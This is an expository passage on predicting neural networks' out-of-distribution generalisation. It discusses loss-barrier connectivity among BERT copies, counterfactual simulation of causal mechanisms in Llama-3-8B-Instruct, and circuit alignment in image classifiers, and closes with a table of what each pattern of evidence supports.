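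Barrier height can miss a bump in the middle of a path. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. The loss never rises above the line between the ends, so the barrier height is zero, even though there is a bump of 0.2 between the two points at 0.3. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any section of the path, which here is 0.2.

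The copies formed two clusters, and the loss rose considerably between clusters but only a little within them. Copies in the smaller cluster tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. The larger cluster did better on the word-overlap test, but it had not simply learned to read correctly either. Its members tended to follow another crude rule, that a sentence implies every grammatical phrase inside it.

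Cluster membership predicted scores on the word-overlap test much better than did the sharpness of the loss around each copy, a property that researchers often associate with poor generalisation. The researchers found similar clusters in models trained to recognise duplicate questions. As these models trained further, those in the middle of a cluster moved deeper into it, while some near the boundary that extrapolated poorly drifted towards the other cluster.

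The clusters are an imperfect guide to the rule. In-distribution accuracy also differed significantly between clusters, so they may partly reflect ordinary performance. Their link with OOD accuracy was gradual, since copies near the boundary between clusters behaved a little like those on the other side. The clusters also predicted poorly whether a copy used a third crude rule, about unbroken sequences of words.

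A barrier also doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. Here are two ReLU networks with a pair of hidden neurons each:

- f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
- g(x) = −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)

The two networks differ only in the order of their neurons, and both output x. But averaging their weights position by position makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Networks that start from different random weights can differ in this way. Juneja and colleagues tried reordering the neurons and found that the copies of BERT already matched without it, probably because they all came from one pretrained model.

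The absence of a barrier proves just as little, because connected solutions can still extrapolate differently, as they did in the two-neuron networks. Connectivity is most useful in networks with a common starting point, as a check on groups the researcher has already identified by their behaviour.

### Causal features

The measures so far compare whole layers or whole networks, so they can't show which parts produce an answer. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang and colleagues focus on those parts. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tried to predict which out-of-distribution questions it would answer correctly.

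In one of their tasks, the model has to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. An algorithm for this compares the price with each bound and then combines the results. The main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computes such intermediate values:

1. On ordinary questions, the researchers locate the activity that carries an intermediate value. They copy activity from one question into another and look for a part that changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.
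2. For a new question, they copy the same part of its activity into several ordinary questions that the model answered correctly.
3. They count how often the model then gives the answer that the copied value calls for. Nine matches out of ten give a score of 0.9, and a high score predicts a correct answer to the new question.

The alternatives were the model's confidence and probes trained to recognise correct answers from internal activity. The table shows how often each method ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one on the price task. Guessing would score 0.5.

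| Method | Ordinary questions | New currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Probe at the last position in the question | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The probe was the best of the three on ordinary questions but lost most of its usefulness when the currency format changed. A researcher who compared the methods only in-distribution would have picked the wrong one. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten cases (five tasks with two out-of-distribution changes each), and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

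Activity inside a model can strongly affect its answers but only weakly predict whether its OOD answers will be correct. This was true of some activity in early layers. The researchers think the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The attention heads that seemed to track nesting in the bracket study were similarly misleading.

Counterfactual simulation also needs a good hypothesis about the algorithm. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the researchers knew only how the model handled the format of the questions, and on ordinary questions the method did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. The method predicts whether an answer will be right, but it doesn't identify the rule that produced a wrong answer. To distinguish two rival rules, a researcher would need to find the intermediate values that each rule requires and test both sets.

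### Circuit alignment

A circuit is the set of neurons and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Two networks can have almost the same activity in a late layer but reach it through different circuits, and then behave differently on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the stability of a network's circuits predicts its OOD accuracy.

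They worked with image classifiers and with collections that show the same categories in several styles. One of these, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven categories. Each network trained on all but one of the styles, and its accuracy on the remaining style was the OOD score. For each pair of training styles, the researchers extracted a circuit for every category and compared the circuits as graphs. With c categories, the alignment score is

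CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − [1/(c(c − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

where Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for category i in one style and the circuit for category j in the other. If the circuits for the same category have an average similarity of 0.8 and those for different categories 0.3, the score is 0.5. A network gets a high score if it recognises a dog in much the same way in photographs and paintings, and recognises a guitar differently.

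The researchers trained 48 networks for PACS, one for each combination of four designs, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and OOD accuracy on PACS and two larger datasets. SVCCA and RSA also measure similarity in activity.

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
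| Held-out accuracy on training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Circuit alignment was clearly the best measure in the table, and it used no images from the test style. However, ordinary held-out accuracy was already a good predictor here, which it can't be when all the networks have the same score. The researchers varied the settings of the 48 networks and fixed the random seeds, so the experiment doesn't show whether circuit alignment can separate networks that differ only in their seed, which is the harder problem in underspecification.

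The comparison with other measures also has a weakness, because Banerjee and colleagues applied CKA, SVCCA and RSA to numerical summaries of the circuits, whereas researchers normally apply them to a layer's activity. They also prove that any measure based on activity can fail to distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. The proof shows that such pairs of networks exist, but it doesn't show that training often produces them.

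Another theorem guarantees that the ranking by alignment becomes stable as the number of sampled styles grows. This ranking matches the ranking by OOD accuracy only if networks with higher accuracy always have higher alignment. Banerjee and colleagues prove a link between accuracy and alignment only for a network with perfect OOD accuracy, and otherwise rely on the observed correlations. With a single training style, the correlation between alignment and OOD accuracy was only about 0.39 to 0.52, so the method needs several kinds of training data.

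Circuit alignment also does not show which rule a network follows. Two networks could have equally stable circuits even if one recognises shapes and the other recognises textures that happen to persist across styles. Only a test in which shape and texture conflict, or a close study of the circuits, would distinguish the two networks.

### The strongest claim for each pattern

The table applies when the researcher has run enough trials to rule out chance and has checked that the inputs themselves didn't cause the failures.

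| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Two networks give different OOD outputs | They compute different functions. |
| Two networks give the same outputs on every tested input | The test found no difference between their functions. They may use different algorithms. |
| A network matches rule A on inputs where the listed rivals disagree with A | A describes its outputs on those inputs better than the listed rivals do. |
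| It also matches A on inputs that separate A from its nearest variants | A predicts its outputs across the conditions tested, and those variants don't. |
| It matches none of the listed rules | None of the listed rules, as specified, describes its outputs under the test conditions. |
| It fails, but succeeds with another response format or scoring method | It has some information about the rule that the original test didn't detect. |
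| It learns tasks close to A faster than tasks close to B | Under that learning procedure, its weights are easier to adapt to A's tasks. |
| Activity or weights divide networks into the same groups as their OOD answers | The groups also differ internally. The division doesn't identify either group's rule. |
| An internal measure predicts OOD accuracy in one population | The measure is useful for similar networks and similar changes in the data. |
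| Changing one internal part alters OOD answers as A predicts | That part helps to produce A's answers on those inputs. |
| Changes to the parts for each step of A alter the answers as A predicts, both in-distribution and OOD | The network carries out those steps of A in both settings, at the level of detail tested. |
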